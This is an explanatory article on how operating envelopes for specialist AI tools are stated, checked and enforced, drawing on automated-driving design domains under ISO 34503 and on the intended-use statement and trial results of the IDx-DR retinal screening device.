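# Operating envelopes for narrow AI tools: how to state, check and enforce where a specialist model may be trusted

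## What an operating envelope is and what it has to do

An operating envelope is a statement of the conditions under which people may rely on a specialist AI model's output. The phrase comes from engineering, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and altitudes at which it can fly safely. Makers of automated vehicles, medical devices and chemical safety software all write such statements, under different names. They need these statements because a trained model can work well in some conditions and badly in others, often with no outward sign of the change.

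Automatic braking for pedestrians is a simple case. The car's sensors look for a person in its path, and the car brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, tested this feature in three 2023 models and published the results in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An adult-sized dummy crossed the track in front of each car, which approached at 25 mph. The researchers varied the dummy's clothes and the road lighting, up to the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. With its low beams on, the Honda CR-V cut its speed by these average amounts:

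| Road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |

The strips were arranged much like those on roadway workers' outfits. The Mazda CX-5 did not slow for them either. The Subaru Forester stopped short of the dummy in every trial but one, when it still slowed by more than 80%. IIHS could not explain why the other two cars had trouble with the strips.

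Moving strips and brighter light both help people recognise someone walking, so a driver would have guessed these results wrongly. The Honda, for example, did better with a white-clad dummy at 10 lux than at 20. The results also go out of date quickly. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes tests by the American motoring club AAA in which night-time avoidance of pedestrians rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. In the same research, high-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance at night and sometimes caused detection to fail completely.

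### Why a trained model has a limited region of reliability

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible on average. This constrains the model's behaviour on inputs like the examples, but not on other inputs. Two models can agree on every training example and disagree completely on an out-of-distribution input (one unlike anything in the training data), and the training data alone cannot show which is right.

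A model may still do well on such inputs. Weather forecasting is a good test because the weather regularly goes beyond the historical record. A physics-based forecast solves equations of atmospheric motion, which stay the same when a record is broken, while an AI forecast depends on patterns in a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier assessment by Zhang and colleagues, in which three AI models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. It then tests four newer systems that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one, scoring them on temperatures and winds over land in 2022 against local records for 1979 to 2021. The AI systems beat the leading physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. As the thresholds moved further past the record, their advantage grew for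 heat but shrank for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion on record heat and confirmed it against station observations.

The scoring may explain part of the earlier failure. A model that minimises squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average will fall short on days that turn out extreme. The good results also have limits. Both papers compare one kind of forecast with another, which is a lower bar than a fixed standard of accuracy, and a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another place the model trained on. Still, training data alone do not determine where a model stops working, so someone has to find that limit.

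### Four kinds of envelope

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design a driving automation system or one of its features. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for the field, includes weather, geography, time of day and road features among these conditions and lets the manufacturer choose them. The manufacturer writes the ODD for its own engineers and testers, and increasingly for the authorities. Draft UN rules require the manufacturer to describe the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and an official there told AFP he expected them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules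 adopted for self-driving cars*. Aviation has borrowed the term for aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

The intended use of a medical device is its general purpose, as its maker states it. The indications for use narrow this to a disease or condition and a group of patients. The maker writes these statements for the regulator, who judges whether the evidence supports them, and for the clinicians who will use the device.

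A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as toxicity, from its structure. Its applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which the developer considers its predictions reliable. The developer defines this domain for toxicologists and regulators, who must decide whether to rely on a prediction about a substance that may never have been tested.

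A use is out of scope if a model's documentation says that the developers advise against it or did not design the model for it. Developers list these uses for people who will download the model or build on it. Because the list includes only out-of-scope uses, it leaves open whether an unlisted use is in scope.

An ODD and an applicability domain describe the situations or inputs a model will face, whereas intended use and out-of-scope use mostly describe what someone wants the model for. A clinic can therefore use a device only for its stated purpose and still give it images from a scanner unlike any that produced its training data.

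### Declared, tested, met and competent

People easily confuse an operating envelope with three other sets of conditions. The envelope is the set of declared conditions, those in which the model may be used. The tested conditions are those in which somebody has measured the model's performance. The conditions met in use are those in which people run it. The competence region is the set of inputs on which the model performs to the required standard, regardless of its documentation.

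BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment. It notes that some of these conditions may lie outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). For example, a shuttle with an ODD that excludes snow may go into service in a city where it snows every January. Usage is not settled, however. The CCAM Taxonomy, a European glossary, lists "target operational domain" as a synonym of ODD in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025). Using the terms as synonyms removes the distinction needed to check whether a system's design suits its deployment.

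The conditions a tool is declared for, tested under and used in can all differ, as a hypothetical pedestrian brake shows. Its maker declares it for dry roads, by day and by night, but tests it only with dummies in dark clothes. Owners drive in all weather.

| Pair | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|
| Declared and tested | The envelope admits a road worker in reflective strips on a dry night, but no test included one. |
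| Declared and met | Owners drive in light rain, which the envelope excludes. |
| Declared and competence | The brake misses the road worker, although the envelope admits the situation. |
| Tested and met | Every dummy wore dark clothes, and many people on the road do not. |
| Tested and competence | The brake works in light rain, where nobody tested it. |
| Met and competence | Cars pass road workers every night, and the brake misses them. |

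A system can do well on a standard test and still fail in conditions the test leaves out. The Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance in the standard IIHS test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue pants. The same car model then did not slow at all for dummies wearing reflective strips.

A maker may have good reason to declare conditions that differ from those its system can handle. SAE International notes that an operational design domain (ODD) may reflect business considerations unrelated to technical limits, such as revenue potential and risk management. A robotaxi company might leave out a suburb that its cars could handle because few people there would pay for a ride. An ODD is therefore weak evidence of what a system cannot do. It is a harder, empirical question whether the conditions people can describe ever match those in which a model works.

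The competence region also depends on the standard of performance, so readers cannot check an envelope that does not state one. IIHS tested each car on low beams in twelve combinations of clothing and lighting. If the brake must cut the car's speed by at least half on average, the CR-V is competent in two of the twelve, the CX-5 in four and the Forester in all twelve. If the standard drops to 30%, the CX-5 is competent in nine and the CR-V in only three. If the standard is a full stop, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 is competent in any.

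### Two ways for an envelope to be wrong

An envelope can include cases in which the model fails. People then rely on a bad output with the maker's apparent approval, and the result can be a collision, a missed diagnosis, or a toxic chemical mistaken for a safe one.

An envelope can also exclude cases in which the model works. Users then lose the benefit of the model, and how much they lose depends on what they use instead. If a weather service had barred AI forecasts for record heat because of the early results, it would have kept using the weaker forecast on the days when warnings matter most. If users learn that they can safely ignore a needlessly strict envelope, they may also have less reason to respect the parts that matter.

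A simple expression puts the two errors side by side. Write D for the declared conditions, C for the competence region and X for a case that comes up in use:

expected cost = a × P(X is in D but not in C) + b × P(X is in C but not in D)

Here a is the average loss from relying on the model where it fails, and b is the average loss from not using it where it works. Narrowing D tends to reduce the first term and increase the second. An envelope that admits nothing eliminates the first term but makes the tool useless. The probabilities depend on the conditions met in use, so an envelope can suit a car in a well-lit town but be unsuitable for the same car on unlit roads full of night-time repair crews.

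How much harm a failure causes depends on whether anyone else is watching. If an automatic emergency brake misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still stop and is no worse off than in a car without the feature. If the driver relies on the brake, or if there is no driver, the same failure may kill someone.

### Who has to notice

Driving has the clearest rules on who keeps watch. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation, with no limits on its operational design domain, or ODD). Emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation in this scheme because it intervenes only for a moment and the human drives throughout. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for envelopes. All three have an ODD, but they differ in who must act when the vehicle leaves it.

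| Level | Who drives inside the ODD | Who must notice the exit | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; a human watches the road and supervises | The human | The human |
| 3 | The system | The system, which asks the human to take over | The human |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system |

At Level 2 the feature can recognise only some of the events on the road, so the driver must supervise it constantly. The definition does not require the feature to check whether it is still inside its ODD. Level 3 and Level 4 features must monitor and enforce their own limits and not engage outside them. A Level 3 system that reaches the edge of its ODD issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. A Level 4 system may also prompt a person in the driver's seat to take over, but if that person is asleep,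 it brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state (a minimal risk condition) on its own.

Deciding when a tool has left its operating envelope takes some judgement. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature whose operational design domain (ODD) requires clearly visible lane lines. The system can continue through a short stretch of faded paint by using its digital map or following the vehicle ahead, but it prompts the human to take over when the lines disappear for longer.

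An official text on driver control assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, allows only systems at Levels 3 to 5 to let the driver disengage from driving, on the ground that only these can manage every situation reasonably expected within their ODD. With an assistance system, the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. But the levels describe the role a design expects of a person, which may differ from what the person does. A driver who stops watching a Level 2 system is still responsible for noticing when the system leaves its ODD, but that responsibility doesn't make the driver any more likely to notice.

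Many specialist models outside driving leave their users in a position like the Level 2 driver's. A toxicity model with no built-in check may return a number for any structure a chemist enters, so the chemist has to notice when a structure resembles nothing in the training data.

### Specified, monitored, enforced

An operating envelope protects people only if it can be specified, monitored and enforced. The people who write it must define it precisely enough for two people to agree whether a given case falls inside, and set it close enough to the competence region to be worth obeying. A person or a runtime monitor (a component that checks the conditions during use) must be able to detect in time that the system has left the envelope. There must also be a way to prevent use outside the boundary or bring that use to a safe end.

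A rule that confines a shuttle to a few mapped streets is easy to state, check and enforce. The operator can draw the boundary on a map, satellite positioning can locate the vehicle, and software can block any route that leaves the area. A rule that excludes situations with pedestrians wearing reflective strips is just as easy to state but harder to check. If the braking system fails to detect such a pedestrian, the same detection cannot show that the system has left its envelope, and enforcement will not be triggered unless something else does.

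## Writing down the driving conditions for an automated vehicle

Makers of automated vehicles can write a precise operational design domain (ODD) using the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). It provides a shared list of attributes, along with rules for turning the list into limits, and applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

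The list began in Britain as PAS 1883, an early version that Khastgir (2020) drew up for the standards body BSI in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. That version informed the international standard, and BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a companion to it. BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025) removes the parts that ISO had superseded, explains the grammar of an ODD further, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. According to BSI's notice inviting comments on the draft, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide also has detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

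### From headings to numbers

ISO 34503 sorts all conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and signs. It includes fixed objects that change or move in place, such as traffic lights and bridges that open for ships. Environmental conditions are weather, light, connectivity and airborne particles such as fog. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

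Each heading branches until it reaches something people can measure. Under scenery, for example, the drivable area includes lanes, which are described by their width, type, direction of travel, speed limit and markings (clear, blurred, temporary or absent). Under environmental conditions, weather includes rainfall, which is measured in millimetres per hour.

An ODD can be written at any level of detail, but under the ISO standard a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. An ODD that permits rainfall without a limit therefore permits a cloudburst. If the system can handle only light rain, its maker has to go one level further and state a limit, which in ISO's example is less than 2.5 mm/h. The standard also calls for an objective measurement for every attribute.

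At the lowest level, an ODD is a set of short statements. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds each one from an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". Each statement is true or false at a particular time and place. If the ODD's author intends all the statements to apply together, the ODD covers only the situations in which every one is true.

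Software can check statements like these only if they are in a form it can read. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that ISO 34503 relies on natural language and defines no standard file format for exchanging ODDs. They rewrote its taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it has no default for the direction of travel, so whoever writes the ODD must choose left or right. ASAM, an association that standardises tools for automotive development, published OpenODD 1.0 (2025), a common machine-readable format that works with spreadsheets as well as code.

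### Permissive and restrictive definitions

A restrictive definition of the operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which the system may operate and excludes everything else. A permissive definition lists only the forbidden conditions and allows everything else. In its earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM illustrates the difference with a blank definition, which allows nothing if it is restrictive. If it is permissive, it allows every attribute in the taxonomy, including lanes too narrow for the car.

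The choice between a restrictive and a permissive ODD matters most when the author forgets a condition. If the ODD doesn't mention tunnels, a car with a restrictive ODD has to hand over control at each one, even if it could have driven through safely. A car with a permissive ODD may drive into tunnels where nobody has tested it. ASAM recommends the restrictive rule for the document as a whole, though individual statements can still contain exceptions, such as "motorways except in rain".

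The concept paper gives another reason, taken from a British catalogue of driving scenarios. Real roads contain conditions that no taxonomy includes. A restrictive ODD clearly excludes them, but a permissive one leaves their status uncertain.

However, nobody can apply the restrictive rule quite literally. No ODD mentions billboards or birds, so a strict reader would put every real road outside the ODD. ASAM therefore judges completeness against the taxonomy. The author must place each attribute in the taxonomy inside or outside the ODD, but can't be expected to cover anything else. In practice, a car that can't detect an unlisted condition will keep driving through it, whatever the document's default.

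ISO 34503 has its own permissive rule for zones, under which everything in a named zone belongs to the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it. An ODD that names a town centre therefore includes any school gates and level crossings there.

### Combining conditions

A system may be safe at 100 km/h on a dry road but only at 70 km/h in rain. With a separate limit for each attribute, its maker would have to cap the speed at 70 km/h in all weather or allow 100 km/h in rain. A conditional statement avoids this by limiting the speed to 70 km/h only when it is raining.

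ISO gives the example of a system with a maximum speed of 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it. Khastgir earlier used the same two figures in miles per hour. Since 70 mph is about 113 km/h, anyone who copied the numbers without their units could set a very different limit. ASAM gives a similar example in which heavy fog lowers the maximum from 80 to 40 km/h, but notes that someone must first define heavy fog.

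### A motorway feature worked in full

The table below is a restrictive ODD for a hypothetical Level 3 feature that keeps a car in its lane on German motorways. Its numbers are illustrative. A real manufacturer would take them from tests.

| Heading | Attribute | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Germany, on stretches included in the maker's map |
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway with a barrier between the two directions |
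| Scenery | Geometry | Curve radius of at least 600 m; slope from −5% to +5% |
| Scenery | Lanes | 2 to 4 in each direction, 3.25 to 4.0 m wide, for ordinary traffic |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Permanent lines on both sides, with no gap longer than 20 m |
| Scenery | Surface | Asphalt or concrete, dry or wet |
| Scenery | Junctions | Entries and exits that the car passes in its lane; no slip roads |
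| Environment | Air temperature | 4 to 40 °C |
| Environment | Wind | Gusts up to 17 m/s |
| Environment | Rainfall | Less than 2.5 mm/h |
| Environment | Snowfall | 0 mm/h |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 200 m |
| Environment | Light | At least 2,000 lux, which rules out night driving |
| Environment | Connectivity | Satellite position accurate to within 1 m |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Motor vehicles at up to 250 km/h; people standing beside stopped vehicles |
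| Dynamic elements | The car | 0 to 100 km/h, without a trailer |
| Conditional | If rainfall is above 0 mm/h | The car's speed is at most 70 km/h |

The two speed limits follow from the distance the car needs to stop. If v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration, then

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose that t is 0.5 seconds and that the car can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3.5 m/s² on a wet one. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) it needs about 91 m to stop on the dry road and 124 m on the wet one. Suppose also that in tests its sensors detect a stationary vehicle at 120 m in clear air but at only 80 m in light rain. The car can then stop in time from 100 km/h on a dry road in clear air, but not in light rain. At 70 km/h in light rain it needs only 64 m, so it can stop in time.

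The row on other traffic includes people beside stopped vehicles. Pedestrians may not use motorways, but drivers get out when their cars break down, so an automated vehicle may still encounter them.

### Five situations

The car is travelling at 90 km/h when a steady drizzle of 1 mm/h begins. The ODD includes this weather only at speeds up to 70 km/h, so the feature has to slow to that speed. A few kilometres later, yellow temporary lines guide traffic through roadworks. The table permits only permanent lines, so the roadworks are outside the ODD and the driver has to take over.

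Next the motorway crosses a river. The table does not mention bridges, and because the definition is restrictive, the bridge falls outside it. A feature that followed the table strictly would hand over control at every bridge. The author surely didn't intend this, and anyone who drove the route with the table in hand would notice the omission.

On another day, the rain has stopped but the road is still wet. Rainfall is 0 mm/h, so the conditional statement no longer applies and the table clearly permits 100 km/h. This is dangerous because the car needs 124 m to stop from that speed on a wet road, and its sensors reach only 120 m ahead. The table ties the lower speed to falling rain, but part of the danger comes from water on the road.

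The table doesn't give a clear answer for the fifth situation, in which a shower falls at 6 mm/h for 20 seconds and then stops. The rainfall exceeds the 2.5 mm/h limit when measured from moment to moment, but its average over a minute is 2 mm/h, which is within the limit. Because the table doesn't specify the period over which to measure the rate, two careful engineers, or two cars, could reach opposite answers.

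ISO lets authors add a time element for such cases, such as allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. Here the author could specify an average over 60 seconds, add bridges to the list, and apply the 70 km/h limit to any wet road. The last change would require the car to detect whether the road is wet.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot in 2026

Mercedes-Benz began offering Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, in Germany in May 2022. It worked in dense traffic and queues at up to 60 km/h, a limit Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The American version had tighter limits. It worked only on specific highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

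These conditions cover place, road, light, weather and speed, which are some of the attributes in the worked table. The original German version also required dense traffic, whereas the worked feature could run on an empty road. Only the speed conditions include numbers. Jacobs writes of clear daylight and Auto.cz of suitable weather, but a driver couldn't tell from either phrase whether the feature would work in drizzle at noon. The car's software must have contained a more exact rule than these descriptions to handle such cases.

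As of 2026, Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of the refreshed S-Class and EQS, the two models that had offered it. Auto.cz reports that Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, conceded that the system came too early and that its narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit. The old hardware lacked the computing power to raise the system's top speed by even 5 km/h, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*. Mercedes plans a successor that works at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but has given no firm date.

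In the meantime, Mercedes-Benz is promoting a Level 2 system that works in a wider range of conditions, including cities, but requires more work from the driver. Drive Pilot's ODD may have been entirely accurate, but it excluded so much ordinary driving that few people could use the feature.

### Common faults

Vague words are the easiest fault to find. In ISO's vocabulary for intelligent transport systems, the entry for *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature for freeways in "fair weather conditions" with "good lane markings". These phrases may be adequate for a definition, but an engineer can't test against them. "Heavy rain" is also untestable until someone defines it with numbers. One ASAM example defines it as more than 5 mm/h with drops more than 1 mm across.

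A numerical limit is still of little use if the car can't measure the quantity. Few cars could measure the size of raindrops. A windscreen rain sensor responds to water on the glass, which depends on the car's speed and spray from lorries as well as on rainfall. ISO requires authors to define attributes so that the system can determine whether it is still inside its ODD. If the car has no sensor for a quantity, the author can choose a different quantity that the car can measure, or leave the check to someone else, such as a dispatcher with a weather service.

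Missing attributes are harder to spot than badly worded ones. The worked table, for example, omits the driver. Every line is satisfied if the driver is asleep on a dry motorway at noon, yet a Level 3 feature depends on someone who can take over. This follows the standard, which keeps the driver's role out of the ODD and covers conditions inside the vehicle in a separate annex. By contrast, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how Rødseth and colleagues included the capabilities of human operators when they adapted the ODD for ships.

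An ODD can also be clear and complete but unsuited to the place where the vehicle will run. In an example from ASAM, a city's stated conditions include dense traffic, cyclists, fog, snow and traffic speeds of up to 60 km/h. A vehicle's ODD allows medium traffic, sun and rain but no cyclists, and limits its speed to 50 km/h. The difference in speed is harmless as long as the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it, but the other differences mean that it is not allowed to drive itself in that city.

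Such a comparison shows whether conditions overlap, but not how often the vehicle will meet conditions it can't handle. Suppose the example feature, which excludes tunnels, is used on a mountain motorway with a tunnel every 5 km. At 100 km/h, the driver would have to take over every three minutes. The feature's ODD would be correct, but hardly anyone would bother to switch it on. The maker could find this out from a map before selling any cars.

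### Tests and monitoring

ISO 34503 does not cover basic test procedures for ODD attributes or requirements for monitoring them, according to its abstract. The scope BSI published for the new PAS 1883 has the same two exclusions. ISO 34503 still calls for both testing and monitoring. It directs developers to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they have defined, and it recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not switch on. It does not specify how many tests are enough or what counts as a pass.

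These gaps are large because conditions combine. A maker would need 1,024 runs (2¹⁰) to test every combination of just a low and a high value for ten attributes, and the worked table has more than ten attributes. Makers have to leave most combinations untested, and two makers could publish the same ODD after very different amounts of testing.

Measurement error in monitoring makes the usable ODD smaller than the written one. If a rain sensor can read 0.5 mm/h too low, the feature in the worked example has to react at a reading of 2.0 mm/h to be sure of staying below 2.5 mm/h. The standard does not require anyone to state this difference.

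ISO expects the system to forecast the edge of its ODD with enough time to spare, but doesn't specify how many seconds. If a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 m in that time. The system can detect the end of a mapped stretch well in advance and ask the driver early to take over. It may get no warning of a cloudburst, and would then have to drive for those 10 seconds in more rain than its ODD allows. The maker therefore has to set the rainfall limit below what the system can handle, and someone has to test the system in rain beyond that limit.

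## Writing the intended use of a medical AI device

The maker of a medical device usually states the device's operating envelope in a sentence or two of prose, without a table of measured limits like the one for the motorway feature. The wording still has to be exact, because regulators use it to decide what the maker must prove.

### Intended use, indications and intended purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, judges a device's intended use from what the maker writes and does, including its labels and advertisements. The indications for use narrow this to a particular condition and group of patients. For example, a device's intended use might be to find eye disease in photographs of the retina, while its indication might be to find one stage of one disease in adults with diabetes.

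Even specialists use "intended use" and "indications for use" interchangeably. In its order on IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, the FDA wrote that the device "is indicated for use by" health care providers. The device's maker, Digital Diagnostics, uses "is intended for use by" in nearly the same sentence on its *Indications for Use* page.

The wording of the intended use determines how a device reaches the market. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A device with a new intended use cannot qualify as equivalent. Its indications for use may differ slightly from those of the existing device if the maker can explain why the difference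 does not create a new intended use.

A maker whose device has no equivalent to cite can ask FDA to create a new class of device, as IDx did in 2018. FDA then set conditions for every later device of that type, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the decision summary that lists them. The maker must supply clinical data that support the indications, test the device under the expected conditions of use, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. Each extra patient group or camera in the intended-use statement therefore adds to the evidence the maker needs.

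European law has one main term, intended purpose, which the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines as the use that the maker gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The intended purpose helps determine the device's risk class, and so how closely an outside body examines it. The maker may not suggest other uses in its advertising. The EU's AI Act attaches further duties to the same term.

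### One statement, phrase by phrase

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was the first AI system in any field of medicine that FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. The table pairs each phrase of the indications in FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* with the trial that supported it.

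| Wording | What the trial did |
|---|---|
| Health care providers | Staff at ten US primary care sites ran the system after four hours of training; none had photographed eyes before |
| Automatically detect | The software gave its result without a human reading the images |
| More than mild diabetic retinopathy | Experts looked for level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye |
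| Adults | Participants were 22 to 84 years old |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | Participants met the criteria of the World Health Organization or the American Diabetes Association |
| Not previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy | Participants had no known retinopathy and no lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters |
| Topcon NW400 | Staff took two photographs of each eye with this camera |

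IDx paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 people in 2017. After the AI gave its result, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs of each person's retinas with a different camera. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the AI's output. Of the 900 people, 819 had both a grade and an AI result.

| | Disease, according to the experts | No disease, according to the experts |
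|---|---|---|
| AI detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| AI did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity figure for how the trial recruited some of its patients.

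Both figures beat the targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The trial's formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75% and specificity exceeded 77.5%, and the device passed on both.

### What the phrases leave open

The meaning of "more than mild" depends on which severity scale the reader uses. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) points out that level 35 is mild on the scale used in the trial but moderate in an international classification. A doctor who knows only the phrase could put the threshold in the wrong place. The indications also do not mention swelling of the central retina, although the trial counted it as disease.

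"Adults" has a similar problem. A 20-year-old is an adult in everyday speech, but the trial enrolled nobody under 22. Digital Diagnostics includes that minimum age in its own version of the statement.

The words "not previously diagnosed" describe a patient's medical history. If two people have identical retinas, but a doctor diagnosed one of them last year and has never examined the other, only the second is inside the envelope. A photograph can't show whether someone has been diagnosed, so the clinic has to ask the patient or check the records.

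The intended-use statement is only part of the envelope. The maker's contraindications exclude patients who have visual symptoms, have had laser treatment of the retina, or are pregnant. FDA also warns that the device does not screen for glaucoma. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the AI returned "not detected" for six of them. The system looks only for diabetic disease, so those results were not necessarily errors, but a patient could easily take "not detected" to mean that their eyes are healthy.

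The choice of patients changes what a positive result means, too. Of the 238 people for whom the AI detected disease, 173 had it, or 73%. To find enough cases, however, the trial had deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Among the other 500 people in the analysis, 19% had the disease. In a clinic where only 10% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about half of all positive results false:

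share of positives that are correct = (0.10 × 0.872) / (0.10 × 0.872 + 0.90 × 0.093) ≈ 51%

A clinic could therefore use the device exactly as indicated and still find that about 49% of its positive results were false, compared with 27% in the trial.

### A check that refuses bad photographs

IDx-DR enforces one part of its envelope itself. Before the system looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks that the four photographs show the right area of the retina and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure. If they fail, the operator tries again, up to three times. If the photographs still fail, the operator dilates the patient's pupils with eye drops and has three more attempts. If those also fail, the system reports insufficient quality and gives no result about disease.

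Almost 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed the drops. Of the 852 people whom the experts could grade, 819 (96.1%) received a result. Abràmoff and colleagues call this figure imageability. It counts people after all their retakes, so the share of individual photographs that passed was lower.

Withholding a result is safer than giving an unreliable one, but a patient without a result may still have the disease. Of the 33 people with no result, 10 had it. If a clinic sent all 33 to a specialist, it would find 183 of the 208 people with the disease, or 88%. If it sent them home, it would find 173, or 83%. According to the warnings in the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, clinics should retest such patients at once or refer them.

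The quality algorithm checks only the image, so it cannot detect that a sharp, well-lit photograph came from someone who is pregnant or already has a diagnosis.

### Why the statement names a camera

In a separate test of consistency, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the AI's outputs agreed 99.6% of the time. They used two cameras, both Topcon NW400s. The test showed that the system tolerates a change of operator or individual camera, but it did not cover other camera models.

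The 2024 trial gives some idea of how much a different camera model could matter. The maker adapted its software to the RetinaVue 700, a cheaper handheld camera that captures a smaller area of the retina at lower contrast, and tested it on 626 new participants at eight primary care sites.

| | Topcon NW400 | RetinaVue 700, with adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 900 | 626 |
| People with a grade and a result | 819 | 567 |
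| Sensitivity, per person | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| Specificity, per person | 90.7% | 82.2% |

The camera probably explains much of the gap, though the patients and the software also differed. The adapted AI missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and experts who read the same handheld photographs missed all 14 too. Most of the damage lay outside the area the camera captured. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the handheld camera is still worthwhile because many more clinics could afford it. By their calculation, it would find more people with the disease overall if it reached at least 1.07 times as many patients. When the trial was published in December 2024, the adapted system was not yet cleared for clinical use.

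A maker can widen this part of a statement by testing more equipment. The FDA clearance form for EyeArt, a competing product, lists three cameras in its indications.

### Do the patients in the evidence match the statement?

The IDx-DR indications cover adults of every race, but the 819 people in the main analysis included only 12 Asian participants and three American Indian or Alaska Native participants. If the disease was as common among the Asian participants as in the rest of the trial, about three of them had it, far too few to measure sensitivity. The trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but with so few participants from these groups, it could have missed a large one.

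Abràmoff and colleagues offer a reason to expect the system to work across groups. Its detectors look for specific signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages, that doctors recognise in patients of any race. This argument is plausible for the disease, but it doesn't show that the photographs will be equally usable across groups. Black participants made up 28% of the people analysed but 47% of the 73 left out. The paper reports no significant difference in race between the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

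How a maker defines the right answer can matter as much as which patients it tests. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, where experts judged the same photographs as the AI. In the 2024 trial, which measured this effect directly, the handheld system's per-eye sensitivity was 97.3% against experts reading its own images but 79.6% against experts with wider photographs and a retinal scan. If a maker says only that its device "detects" a disease, readers cannot tell which comparison it used.

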